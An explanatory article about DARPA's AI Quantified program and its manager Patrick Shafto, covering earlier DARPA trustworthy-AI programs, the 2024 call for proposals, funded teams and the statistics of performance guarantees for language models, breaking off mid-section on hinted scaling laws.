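# DARPA's AI Quantified program and its manager, Patrick Shafto

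## Patrick Shafto and DARPA's earlier work on trustworthy AI

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) is a research program of the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its researchers are testing whether mathematics, combined with measurement, can guarantee what a generative AI model will and will not be able to do. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or other material. Patrick Shafto, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University, manages the program.

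DARPA announced AIQ in May 2024 in *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), which compared AI with bridges, jets and rockets. Engineers use mathematics to work out what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, and developers mostly learn what one can do by trying it. Two months earlier, Matt Turek, then deputy director of the DARPA office that started AIQ, gave some reasons this matters to the armed forces in an interview published as CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He said that companies can start with the uses that make business sense, while an adversary may dictate where the military uses AI. The stakes are also much higher when a tool recommends a life-or-death decision than when it summarizes paperwork, and Turek's office wanted "AI that we can bet our lives on".

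### How DARPA works

The US government created DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency is part of the defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and by DARPA's own figures had a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026. It pays universities, companies and institutes to do its research and calls them performers. Six technical offices run its programs. AIQ began in the Information Innovation Office, whose work included AI and cybersecurity. The agency's current list of offices doesn't include that name, but it does include an Information Processing Techniques Office.

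A DARPA program usually starts with a proposal from a program manager, who then chooses its teams and oversees their work. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, managers typically serve less than five years. A former manager put the maximum at six in CRA's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). Shafto arrived in September 2023, so under that limit he would have to leave by September 2029.

Turek described a range of purposes for DARPA's programs. At one end, DARPA builds something soldiers need and gets it to them quickly. At the other, it funds the creation of a new research community because the military will want its findings. AIQ is much nearer the second. The agency framed it as a hypothesis to test, so it could be proved wrong. That is less unusual at DARPA than it would be elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a briefing for US lawmakers,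 lists tolerance for failure as part of the agency's culture.

### Generalization and guarantees

Generalization is how far a model's performance on tested questions carries over to untested ones. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, may take ibuprofen, and the model correctly warns of bleeding. Then someone else types, "My dad's on warfarin and his knee hurts, is Advil OK?" Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, so if the model says yes, it has failed to generalize to a rewording of the question, even though it would have scored perfectly on a test containing only the first version.

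Exams work on people because a pharmacist who gets the first question right will almost certainly get the second one right too. On its program page, *AIQ*, DARPA objects that current evaluation gives AI systems the same kind of quiz, with "no reason to believe" the answers would survive even simple rewordings. A good model handles most rewordings, so this objection is too strong, but the model's score doesn't show which ones it will miss.

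A guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a model's performance will stay within stated bounds, often with a stated probability. For example, suppose a model answers 94 percent of 2,000 test questions correctly. That score alone is not a guarantee, but it supports one: if future questions come at random from the same source, then with 95 percent confidence the model will answer at least 91 percent of them correctly. Statisticians have known how to prove such statements for decades, but the guarantee depends on the assumption about where the questions come from. If the worried son phrases things in a way that would never appear in that source, the guarantee no longer covers him. AIQ is trying to do the hard part, which is to prove something useful under an assumption that real users might actually satisfy.

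### Shafto's career and research

Shafto's background is in psychology. He received his doctorate from Northeastern University in 2004 and spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. His old faculty page, *Patrick Shafto, PhD*, lists him as an associate professor of psychology and computer science at the University of Louisville, due to move to Rutgers University–Newark in the fall of 2015 to teach mathematics and computer science. According to DARPA's official biography, *Patrick Shafto*, he co-founded Redpoll, a startup working on "human-centered AI", and was its chief scientist from 2019 to 2023. He also spent the two years before DARPA as a member of the mathematics school at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton. He runs two DARPA programs besides AIQ, one of them on AI for mathematics.

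His research treats teaching and learning as two linked problems of statistical inference. The starting point is Bayes' theorem, which gives the belief a rational learner should hold in a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *P(h)* is the learner's belief beforehand, and *P(d | h)* is the chance of seeing that data if the hypothesis is true. The second quantity depends on where the data came from. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, pointed out that most models of learning took the data to be some kind of random sample. A teacher does not pick examples at random. A good teacher picks the ones most likely to lead the learner to the right idea, and a learner who realizes this can draw stronger conclusions from them. In symbols, with *T* for the teacher and *L* for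 the learner:

$$P_T(d\mid h)\propto P_L(h\mid d),\qquad P_L(h\mid d)\propto P_T(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

A teacher's choice of example depends on how the learner reasons, and the learner's conclusion depends on how the teacher chooses, so one solves the problem by going back and forth between the two. Imagine a child who thinks a new word is equally likely to mean "dog" or "pet". The only pictures available are a dog and a cat, and someone points to the dog. If the picture was a random example of the word's meaning, the child should put the probability of "dog" at 2/3, since "pet" would have produced the cat half the time. But a teacher who knows how the child reasons would choose the cat three times out of four to convey "pet", because the cat rules out "dog". A child who knows this about the teacher should raise the probability of "dog" to 4/5. Another round of reasoning about the same picture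 makes it 6/7, and further rounds bring it as close to certainty as one likes.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with "teaching games", in which people first chose examples to convey a concept they knew and then guessed concepts from examples a teacher had chosen. The model fitted people's choices well across three experiments, which used rules, prototypes and causal structures as the concepts.

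A later paper is closer in spirit to AIQ. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), with Shafto as the last author, objected that the existing models were algorithms. Researchers could run them and compare the output with human behavior, but the models gave no general account of why cooperation works or when it should fail. The group therefore recast the problem as optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of dirt into a new shape with the least effort, with probability in place of dirt. The back-and-forth in the example above turns out to be Sinkhorn scaling, a known procedure that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both add up correctly.

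That gave the group theorems to work with. Teacher and learner never have exactly the same picture of each other, but Wang and colleagues proved that the exchange is robust to small mismatches: as the mismatch shrinks to zero, the resulting plan converges to the ideal one, provided the scaling procedure converges in both cases. They also analyzed a greedy way of choosing data that makes communication unstable. The robustness result has the stated assumptions and proved conclusion that a guarantee should have, but convergence alone does not quantify how much harm a mismatch of a given size will do.

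### Explainable AI, where Shafto was a performer

Before becoming a DARPA program manager, Shafto led a research team in the agency's Explainable AI (XAI) program. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), list Rutgers among the eleven teams developing XAI systems and thank Shafto as its principal investigator. David Gunning created and ran XAI, so he had direct knowledge of the program.

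XAI began in May 2017, when deep neural networks had become the most accurate systems available and also the hardest to understand. The program's goal was "appropriate" trust, meaning that users should know when to rely on a system and when not to. Some teams altered neural networks so that their internal features would make sense to people, others used models with a more readable structure, and others treated a finished model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behavior. A separate team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation.

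The Rutgers team turned Shafto's theory of teaching into a method of explanation. The method treats the AI system's conclusion as the thing to teach and the user as the learner, and software selects the few examples most likely to lead the user to that conclusion. With GE Healthcare, the team applied this to chest X-rays, using other images an algorithm had learned from to explain why it had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. Radiologists in the user study could then predict the algorithm's diagnoses better than they could predict the condition itself, according to Turek's slides in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. This is a good result, because an explanation of a fallible system should convey what the system will do, including its mistakes. People do not expect those mistakes by default. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports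 experiments in which participants assumed that the AI would classify images as they would, and well-chosen examples made them less likely to assume this.

XAI ended in 2021, after user studies with about 12,700 participants. Turek, who had taken over the program from Gunning, reported that people preferred systems that provided explanations. But the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough to need one, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. In the CSIS interview three years later, Turek thought a lot remained to be done. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that language models readily produce explanations for their answers, but that these often have little to do with what caused the answers.

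### Robustness and assurance

The next program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), came out of a spending campaign of more than $2 billion that DARPA announced in September 2018. In *AI Next Campaign*, the agency conceded that "the failure modes of AI technologies are poorly understood". DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with an already famous example of such a failure. Researchers had altered a stop sign in a way that would fool no human driver, but a self-driving car's vision software read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

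For GARD, a trustworthy system was one that an enemy could not trick. Existing defenses each worked against a particular attack, and attackers simply moved on to another. GARD's teams were supposed to find defenses against broad categories of attack, and to lay theoretical foundations that would show where machine learning is vulnerable and why. The products listed in DARPA's *GARD* are more practical than that:

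- Armory, a virtual testbed for running repeatable trials of defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for attacking and defending one's own models
- APRICOT, a set of images of physical "patches" that confuse object detectors
- a collection of deliberately typical defenses from Google Research, for others to practice on

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's last year, and that some of the tools went to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. Although GARD had "guaranteeing" in its name and theory among its aims, it is known today mainly for test software. That software is useful, and researchers outside the military can download it, but the precedent is not encouraging for AIQ's theorists.

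Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) took a different approach, combining neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Its program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, thought these hybrids might be easier to check than a neural network alone. He informally defined trust as confidence in an autonomous system's ability "to perform an underspecified task", in a statement that IC News reprinted as *DARPA launches ANSR program*. Some teams were to build the hybrids, while others worked on collecting evidence that they behave correctly and on quantifying the risk in a given mission. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was the tester. The plan was to start in video-game environments and finish with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system would carry out a surveillance and reconnaissance mission. It is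 unclear whether that exercise has taken place.

AIQ's closest forerunner may be a lesser-known program, Assured Autonomy. Its researchers adapted formal methods, which computer scientists use to prove that software is correct, to systems that learn. Turek told CSIS that one team built a learned system for avoiding other aircraft and tested it in a real plane. He said the achievement was limited to "certain classes of machine learning algorithms".

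### From building systems to predicting them

In the same interview, Turek said that better evaluation of AI systems, especially for critical decisions, was one of the most important problems in the field and that he hoped DARPA would invest in it. AIQ followed in May. Most of the earlier teams had tried to make AI easier to trust by changing it. They added explanations, hardened it against attack, or built it partly out of rules. AIQ's teams instead try to predict how well existing models will perform, and the 2024 call for proposals set targets for how good those predictions should be.

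AIQ breaks only partly with DARPA's earlier work. Like AIQ, XAI's black-box teams took models as given. The Rutgers experiments judged an explanation partly by whether a person could predict the model's behavior afterwards, whereas in AIQ the prediction has to come from a theorem.

There is a practical reason to start from existing models. Turek observed that the leading models train on nearly everything on the internet, and that the government has much less data and computing power. A military that cannot build such models will end up using other people's, and will need to know what they can do. The drawback is that AIQ's theorists, unlike the ANSR teams, cannot choose a design that makes proofs easier, because a commercial language model's design is already fixed.

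## The 2024 call for proposals and how the program is designed

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals dated June 4, sets the rules for AIQ. The agency wanted "revolutionary advances" and ruled out research that would mainly improve on existing practice. Applicants had three weeks to submit a two-page abstract, and only those who got an encouraging reply could submit a full proposal.

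### Why DARPA thought testing needed a theory

DARPA's main complaint was that existing ways of testing AI were ad hoc, covered only the simplest capabilities and lacked a rigorous theory. Shafto had said in DARPA's announcement the week before that "we want guarantees about generalization, and math is required for that."

DARPA supported the complaint with two papers from 2023, one of them about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues had plotted models' accuracy against their scale in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On some tasks, small models did no better than chance, and then larger ones suddenly did much better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). Models appeared unable to do it until their training took more than about 10²² arithmetic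 operations, when accuracy began to rise. This is a problem for testers, because they can't use results from smaller models to predict what a larger one will do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*⁵, which rises from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Steady progress on digits therefore looks sudden when only fully correct answers are counted.

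DARPA told applicants that research had shown these abilities to be a consequence of "uninformed evaluation based on improper scoring metrics". This was a stronger claim than Schaeffer and colleagues had made. Their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), concludes only that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". Later accounts are also more careful. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), gentler metrics smoothed out the curves for some abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the matter as disputed, although it accepts that underlying measures, such as how well a model predicts the next word, improve smoothly.

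It is also reasonable to score only the whole answer. A pilot can't use a five-digit grid reference with one wrong digit, so for the pilot the jump in performance is real. AIQ could use the result by predicting the quantity that changes smoothly, then calculating from it the score that people care about. That calculation also requires assumptions. For example, the probability of getting all five digits right is *p*⁵ only if errors in different digits are independent.

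The other paper was *Scalable extraction of training data from (production) language models* (2023) by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. DARPA cited it as evidence that simple prompts can extract training data from a model, thousands of characters at a time, and that larger and more capable models leak more. If an intelligence agency trained a model on its own documents, anyone who could type to the model might be able to read them. But this is a weak argument for AIQ in particular, because predicting a model's test scores will not stop it from reproducing a document, and the research plan in the call does not return to leaks.

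### The three capability levels

AIQ's mathematicians can work on questions at any of three scales. IC News' *DARPA schedules AIQ Proposers Day*, a notice of a meeting for would-be applicants, gives the plainest definitions. A specific problem is about how an individual input leads to an output. A class of problems is a collection of inputs with their outputs. A natural class is the set of inputs on which a model is "well-behaved" because of its architecture or its training data.

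| Capability level | Example question | Test planned in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problem | A model correctly warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Will it also be right about Advil? | Predict the score on questions held back from the theory team |
| Class of problems | Can the model spot dangerous drug combinations in general, including in patients with kidney disease? | Predict responses across an ability, a type of problem or a subject area |
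| Natural class | Would Llama or Phi-2 perform better on logical reasoning? | Choose the best model for a given class |

The question about Llama, Meta's family of open models, and Phi-2, a small one from Microsoft, is DARPA's own.

For specific problems, DARPA let applicants use any mathematics they could defend, but made some suggestions. One was Lipschitz continuity, which limits how steeply a function can change. If *s(x)* is a model's score on question *x*, and *d(x, y)* is the distance between two questions on some scale, the condition is

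$$|s(x)-s(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)$$

When *L* is small, neighboring questions must have similar scores, so a good result on one carries over to the others. Other suggestions were limits on curvature, which constrain the geometry of the problem, and scaling laws, which could link a model's skill at predicting text to its other capabilities.

DARPA also suggested information bounds, which can prove that a model will fail. Suppose a truck is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 map squares, so that locating it takes 10 bits of information, and everything the model has to go on supplies at most 4 bits. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

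$$P(\text{error})\ge 1-\frac{4+1}{\log_2 1024}=\frac{1}{2}$$

No model, however large, could find the truck more than half the time. The proof assumes only that the 4-bit limit is correct and doesn't depend on how the model works, whereas guarantees of success usually require more assumptions.

Classes of problems are hard to assess because people combine skills in ways nobody has tested. DARPA pointed to Arora and Goyal's *A theory for emergence of complex skills in language models* (2023) as a way to infer the hidden skills behind a model's answers. If testers could measure those skills separately, they might predict how the model will do on tasks that combine them. For example, if a model reads maps correctly 95 percent of the time and converts units correctly 90 percent of the time, it should succeed on a task that needs both between 85 and 90 percent of the time, depending on how often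 the two errors coincide. But this assumes that each skill works as well in combination as it does alone, which a theory of composition has to establish.

Topology, the study of shape, might help show whether the questions in a class belong together. DARPA cited *Geometric anomaly detection in data* (2020) by Stolz, Tanner and colleagues. Researchers can treat each question as a point in space and count the independent directions in which nearby questions vary. If the count is the same everywhere, the class may form one smooth sheet. If it changes, perhaps because two sheets cross, good results on one side may not carry over to the other.

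Natural classes concern what DARPA called the inverse problem, which is to find the architecture that suits a given job. The suggested tool was optimal transport, which Shafto's group had applied to teaching. Most language models are transformers, in which each word gives the other words weights that add up to one. In *Sinkformers* (2022), Sander, Ablin and colleagues used Sinkhorn scaling, which also appeared in Shafto's work, to make the weights that each word receives add up to one as well. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues treated words as particles that move as they pass through the model's layers.

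DARPA liked this line of work because it can describe a model's behavior before anyone trains it. However, Sinkformers differ from the transformers that companies sell, and an analysis that omits training misses much of why some models have more knowledge than others. The planned test is also much easier than the inverse problem. Anyone with copies of Llama and Phi-2 can give both a logic test and see which scores higher. A theory is useful here if researchers can use it to predict the higher scorer without the test, or to choose a design for a model that doesn't exist yet.

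### Theory teams and evaluation teams

DARPA divided the work between two kinds of team. Theory teams, led by people such as mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or statisticians, derive results about generalization and write software to demonstrate them. Evaluation teams, made up of computational, cognitive or behavioral scientists, check those results on real models at scale. An organization could apply for both roles, but DARPA would not select it for both, even as a subcontractor, so no organization checks its own results. A government team helps the evaluation teams design the tests.

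These tests were to use open models, which anyone can download. DARPA specified Llama plus one of five others, including Phi-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, to show that a result wasn't peculiar to one design. The program is concerned with models that the military cannot look inside. The government's contracting notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), gives the goal as assessing capabilities "without access to internals", but explains that open models will speed up the work because commercial ones have similar architectures. DARPA also planned to "close" the open models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further, so that the theory teams would presumably face a model whose exact parameters they had not seen. Using open models this way is sensible, but outsiders often cannot check how similar a commercial model's architecture is.

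AIQ is very open for a military program. DARPA strongly encouraged teams to release their software under permissive licenses and keep it in public repositories. It would not accept classified proposals and did not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research. Other countries' armed forces can use the results, but a guarantee is more believable if outsiders have had a chance to look for flaws in it. In May, DARPA had also said it would work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency.

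### Schedule and targets

The program has two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers architectures and combinations of classes. DARPA told applicants to budget for a start on January 15, 2025, so the first phase would end in July 2026 and the second in January 2028.

A table in the call sets out metrics for both kinds of team in each phase. The one number DARPA gives in the text is for specific problems, where a theory team's predictions should be within 5 percent of the test value. DARPA suggests leave-*k*-out cross-validation, in which researchers set aside *k* questions, study the model's results on the rest, and predict its score on those *k* questions. Both kinds of team need results for more than one model.

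Five percent is a loose target for life-or-death work. If a team predicts a score of 98 percent and the model scores 94 percent, the prediction meets the target, even though the model made three times as many errors as predicted.

DARPA amended the call several times. The first amendment, issued the same day as the call, added criteria for judging abstracts but didn't change the research plan. By the fourth, the deadlines had moved to June 28 for abstracts and August 20 for full proposals, according to GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* gives the same August date. GrantExec's summary lists the same capability levels, teams and phases as the original call but doesn't mention the 5 percent target, so DARPA may have changed it later.

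### Two worked examples

The two examples here are illustrations with invented numbers, not results from AIQ.

The first uses Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963. Let *p* be a model's true accuracy on some source of questions, and let *p̂* be its measured accuracy on *n* questions drawn independently from that source. Then

$$P\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

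To get within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, set both *ε* and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 737.8$$

so 738 questions are enough. The tester needs to know nothing about the inside of the model, and it makes no difference how complicated the model is.

Questions set aside at random come from the same source as the rest, so a team with enough questions could meet the 5 percent target by predicting that the second score will equal the first. Luck affects both scores, so the team needs more questions than if it affected only one, but 1,476 in each half would put the scores within 5 percentage points of each other at least 95 percent of the time. The target is therefore a real challenge for theorists only if questions are scarce or the ones set aside are of a different kind.

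Real users also ask kinds of questions that aren't on the test. Suppose a model scores 94 percent on the 738 test questions, and its guaranteed accuracy is therefore at least 89 percent. If 30 percent of users' questions are of a type missing from the test, and the model gets 60 percent of those and 94 percent of the others right, its overall accuracy is about 84 percent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee doesn't cover these users' mix of questions.

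The 5-point margin also assumes that the questions are independent. To address DARPA's complaint about rewordings, a tester might write 123 questions and word each one six ways, for a total of 738. If the model always gets all six versions of a question right or all six wrong, the test effectively has only 123 questions, and the margin grows to 12 points.

Lipschitz continuity is better suited to questions that differ from the tested ones. Let a model's score on a question be the chance that it answers correctly when someone asks repeatedly. If that score is 0.90, and scores change by at most *L* = 0.5 per unit of distance, then for any question *y* at distance 0.1

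$$s(y)\ge 0.90-0.5\times 0.1=0.85$$

It doesn't matter who asked *y* or why. But someone has to define the distance and justify the value of *L*, and a small change in wording, such as adding "not" to a question, can reverse the right answer. If the model's score drops from 0.90 to 0.30 between two questions only 0.1 apart, *L* must be at least 6. With *L* = 6, a score of 0.90 guarantees only 0.30 at distance 0.1 and nothing at distance 0.15.

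### The objection about assumptions

The main objection to AIQ is that a guarantee is valid only if its assumptions are true, as both examples show. A guarantee that doesn't apply could be worse than none if it leads a commander to stop checking the model's answers.

DARPA's reply is that the program's researchers will test the assumptions. It required theory teams to identify the "key assumptions" behind the accuracy they predict at scale, and assigned evaluation teams to check the results. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how one evaluation team planned to do this by recording the constraints and claims attached to each system and generating difficult questions from outside the usual subject areas. DARPA never promised to get guarantees from mathematics alone, and in his 2026 keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto likewise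 described them as coming from theory and measurement together.

One pair of nearby questions with very different scores is enough to refute *L* = 0.5, but finding no such pair in testing proves much less. If evaluators check 738 randomly chosen pairs and find no violations, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.4 percent of pairs from the same source violate the limit. The guarantee now allows exceptions and again depends on an assumption about the source of the questions. That assumption fails if an enemy chooses questions to find the exceptions.

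This limits what AIQ can promise, but it doesn't make the program pointless. A bridge engineer's calculations also depend on assumptions about the strength of the steel and the weight of the traffic, which people manage by testing the steel and posting a weight limit. Writing an assumption down gives users something to check. A hospital could compare its patients' questions with the ones in the test, and stop relying on the guarantee if they differ too much. This would be harder than weighing a truck, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a new question is from the old ones.

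## The funded teams and their theories, from 2025

There seems to be no complete public list of AIQ's performers. Kitware, the software company that leads an evaluation team, wrote in December 2025 that the program had "a large number of performer teams" but did not name the others. Contract notices and the acknowledgments in research papers identify some of them.

SRI International, a research institute in California, won a contract worth $1,768,725 on May 15, 2025. DARPA's notice of the award doesn't describe the work. Four days later, Kitware won a contract worth up to $3,715,656, according to its award notice. According to HigherGov's *HR001125CE017* (2025), a record of the Kitware contract from that month, the work up to November 9, 2026 was worth about $2 million. The rest depended on DARPA extending the contract, which could run until May 2028. These dates fit the program's two 18-month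 phases, with a start almost four months later than DARPA had planned.

Universities usually get grants or cooperative agreements, which do not appear in contract notices like these. Their researchers do acknowledge the money in papers.

| Recipient | Amount | Public link to AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Kitware | Up to $3,715,656 | Contract notice |
| SRI International | $1,768,725 | Contract notice |
| University of Maryland (Soheil Feizi's group) | Probably part of a $1.8 million award | Acknowledgment in a paper |
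| Harvard University (Cengiz Pehlevan) | Not stated | Acknowledgments in two papers |
| UCLA (Guido Montúfar) | Not stated | Acknowledgment in a paper |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | Not stated | Acknowledgment in a paper |

The Maryland amount is uncertain because the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* doesn't mention AIQ. The award went to Feizi and Furong Huang at Maryland and Andrew Wilson at New York University. Feizi's group later acknowledged an AIQ grant in a paper on the first of the award's three aims, so the award and the grant are very likely the same money. Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford has a DARPA agreement numbered one below Montúfar's AIQ grant, but this is weaker evidence of AIQ funding and not enough to include Hashimoto in the table.

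### Rewording the question

The Maryland and New York team wants language models to answer consistently when people reword a question, handle unfamiliar tasks and resist manipulation. To help models resist manipulation, the researchers are modeling an AI's decisions as a step-by-step conversation and using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to keep it on course. Feizi called the goal "a certifiable safety net".

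The published work on rewording measures how much it changes models' answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took 2,781 questions from four public benchmarks, two on facts and two on math, and had GPT-4.1-mini write several versions of each. They discarded versions that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. They then put the questions to 13 models with the randomness in the models' answers switched off, so if a model's answer changed, the wording had to be the cause.

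Average scores usually moved by less than 5 percentage points, but only because many individual changes canceled out. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0 percent of the original questions right, but its results varied with the wording for 15 percent of the questions. For the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, results varied for 48 percent.

Some of the large figures are less alarming than they look, because Faghih and colleagues counted declining to answer a factual question as a separate result. One small model's results varied on 47 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual benchmark. It got only about 1 percent of the questions right, so it must mostly have been switching between a wrong answer and no answer.

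Flawed rewordings could also explain some of the inconsistency. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the software 92 to 98 percent of the time that both versions had the same meaning. If a question has five rewordings, and each has a 4 percent chance of changing the meaning, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one does. That is more than the 15 percent of questions on which GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers. However, the group reports that stricter checks did not change its conclusions.

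As a remedy, the researchers also had the models reword each question for themselves before answering. Six of the seven models tested got more SimpleQA questions right, but five of those six added far more wrong answers than right ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent.

This study belongs to AIQ's first capability level, specific problems. It shows that a model's right answer to one wording of a problem is weak evidence that it will answer another wording correctly. Larger models were more consistent, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

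### How smoothing can certify an answer

Wilson told the university that the team would use smoothing. In robustness research, this usually means averaging a model's behavior over random changes to its input, because it is easier to prove things about the average than about the model itself. The announcement doesn't give the team's exact method.

Suppose software randomly rewords every question before the model receives it. Let *D_x(z)* be the chance that question *x* becomes wording *z*, and let *s(z)* be the chance that the model answers *z* correctly. The smoothed score is the average

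$$g(x)=\sum_z D_x(z)\,s(z)$$

and for any two questions *x* and *y*,

$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |D_x(z)-D_y(z)|$$

The right-hand side is 0 if the two questions turn into the same wordings equally often, and 1 if they have no wordings in common. The proof is that where the two sets of wordings overlap, the model gets the same inputs and does equally well, so only the part that doesn't overlap can make its performance on the two questions differ.

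For example, the two ways of asking whether a patient on warfarin can have ibuprofen might have rewordings that overlap by 80 percent. If the smoothed score for one question is 0.90, the score for the other must then be at least 0.70. A tester would have to estimate the 0.90 by running the model on random rewordings. With 738 of them, Hoeffding's inequality again gives a 5-point margin, which lowers the guarantee for the other question to 0.65.

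This limit comes from the software and applies to any model, whereas someone has to justify the limit in Lipschitz continuity. But 738 runs is a lot for one question, and someone has to be able to calculate the overlap. If the software is a language model, it may produce so many different wordings that two questions hardly ever share one, which makes the bound useless. A certificate of consistency also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, because a model that gets every wording wrong is perfectly consistent.

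The Maryland data suggest that averaging over wordings need not reduce accuracy much. When Faghih and colleagues used the most common result across all versions of each GSM8K question, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6 percent, compared with 94.0 on the originals. However, the vote covered a handful of rewordings and had no certificate.

### A proved bound on predicting text

Wilson has also worked on another kind of smoothing, which changes the model's output instead of its input. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), with Wilson as a senior author, used it to prove a guarantee for language models that have had only their initial training. The paper is an example of what smoothing can do, but the Maryland announcement doesn't mention it, so it isn't a known product of AIQ.

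A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was zero, the loss is infinite, and a single such token would ruin any guarantee about the average. The remedy is to mix in a little blind guessing:

$$p_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V}$$

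Here *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and *α* = 0.1, each one gets a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss cannot exceed 13.1.

Once the worst case has a ceiling, it is possible to bound how far a model's expected loss *R* can exceed its measured loss *R̂* on the training text:

$$R\le \hat R + C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+Q,\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

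*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *b* the number of bits used to store each parameter. *Σ* measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and *Q* is the harm done by rounding the parameters to *b* bits. The idea behind *C* is that a model that takes few bits to store relative to the amount of text it learned from can't have memorized most of that text, so it must have learned patterns that hold more widely.

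In a typical case, with 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues calculate that the extra loss is at most about 1.8, on top of a training loss of about 2. A loss of 2 is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 is like choosing among 45. Blind guessing would mean choosing among 50,000, so the bound is informative but loose. The group evaluated it on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Both *Σ* and *Q* shrink as the models grow, so the bound gets tighter.

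The result is a proved guarantee, but it holds only under narrow conditions. It applies to a rounded and smoothed copy of the model. It is also limited to new tokens that follow the same passages the model saw in training, so it doesn't cover new documents or users' questions. Calculating it requires the training data, which companies rarely release. It doesn't fit any of AIQ's capability levels, because no one has a reliable formula for converting loss on the next token into a score on a subject such as drug interactions.

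### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, went straight for the score. AIQ supported Liang, one of the paper's nine authors. The project tackles the forecasting problem that emergent abilities pose, when small models all score near zero.

Their solution is to make the test easier by giving the models hints. In one version, the model gets the first part of a worked solution, and in another it gets the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third version uses a stronger model as a teacher, which has the full solution and influences each token that the weaker model writes. In every version, the researchers can adjust the amount of help, *H*, from no hint upwards.

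Accuracy rose smoothly as they turned the dial, even for models that scored close to zero without help. More help also had much the same effect as more training. The group therefore fitted one S-shaped curve to both:

$$\text{accuracy}=\max\bigl(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

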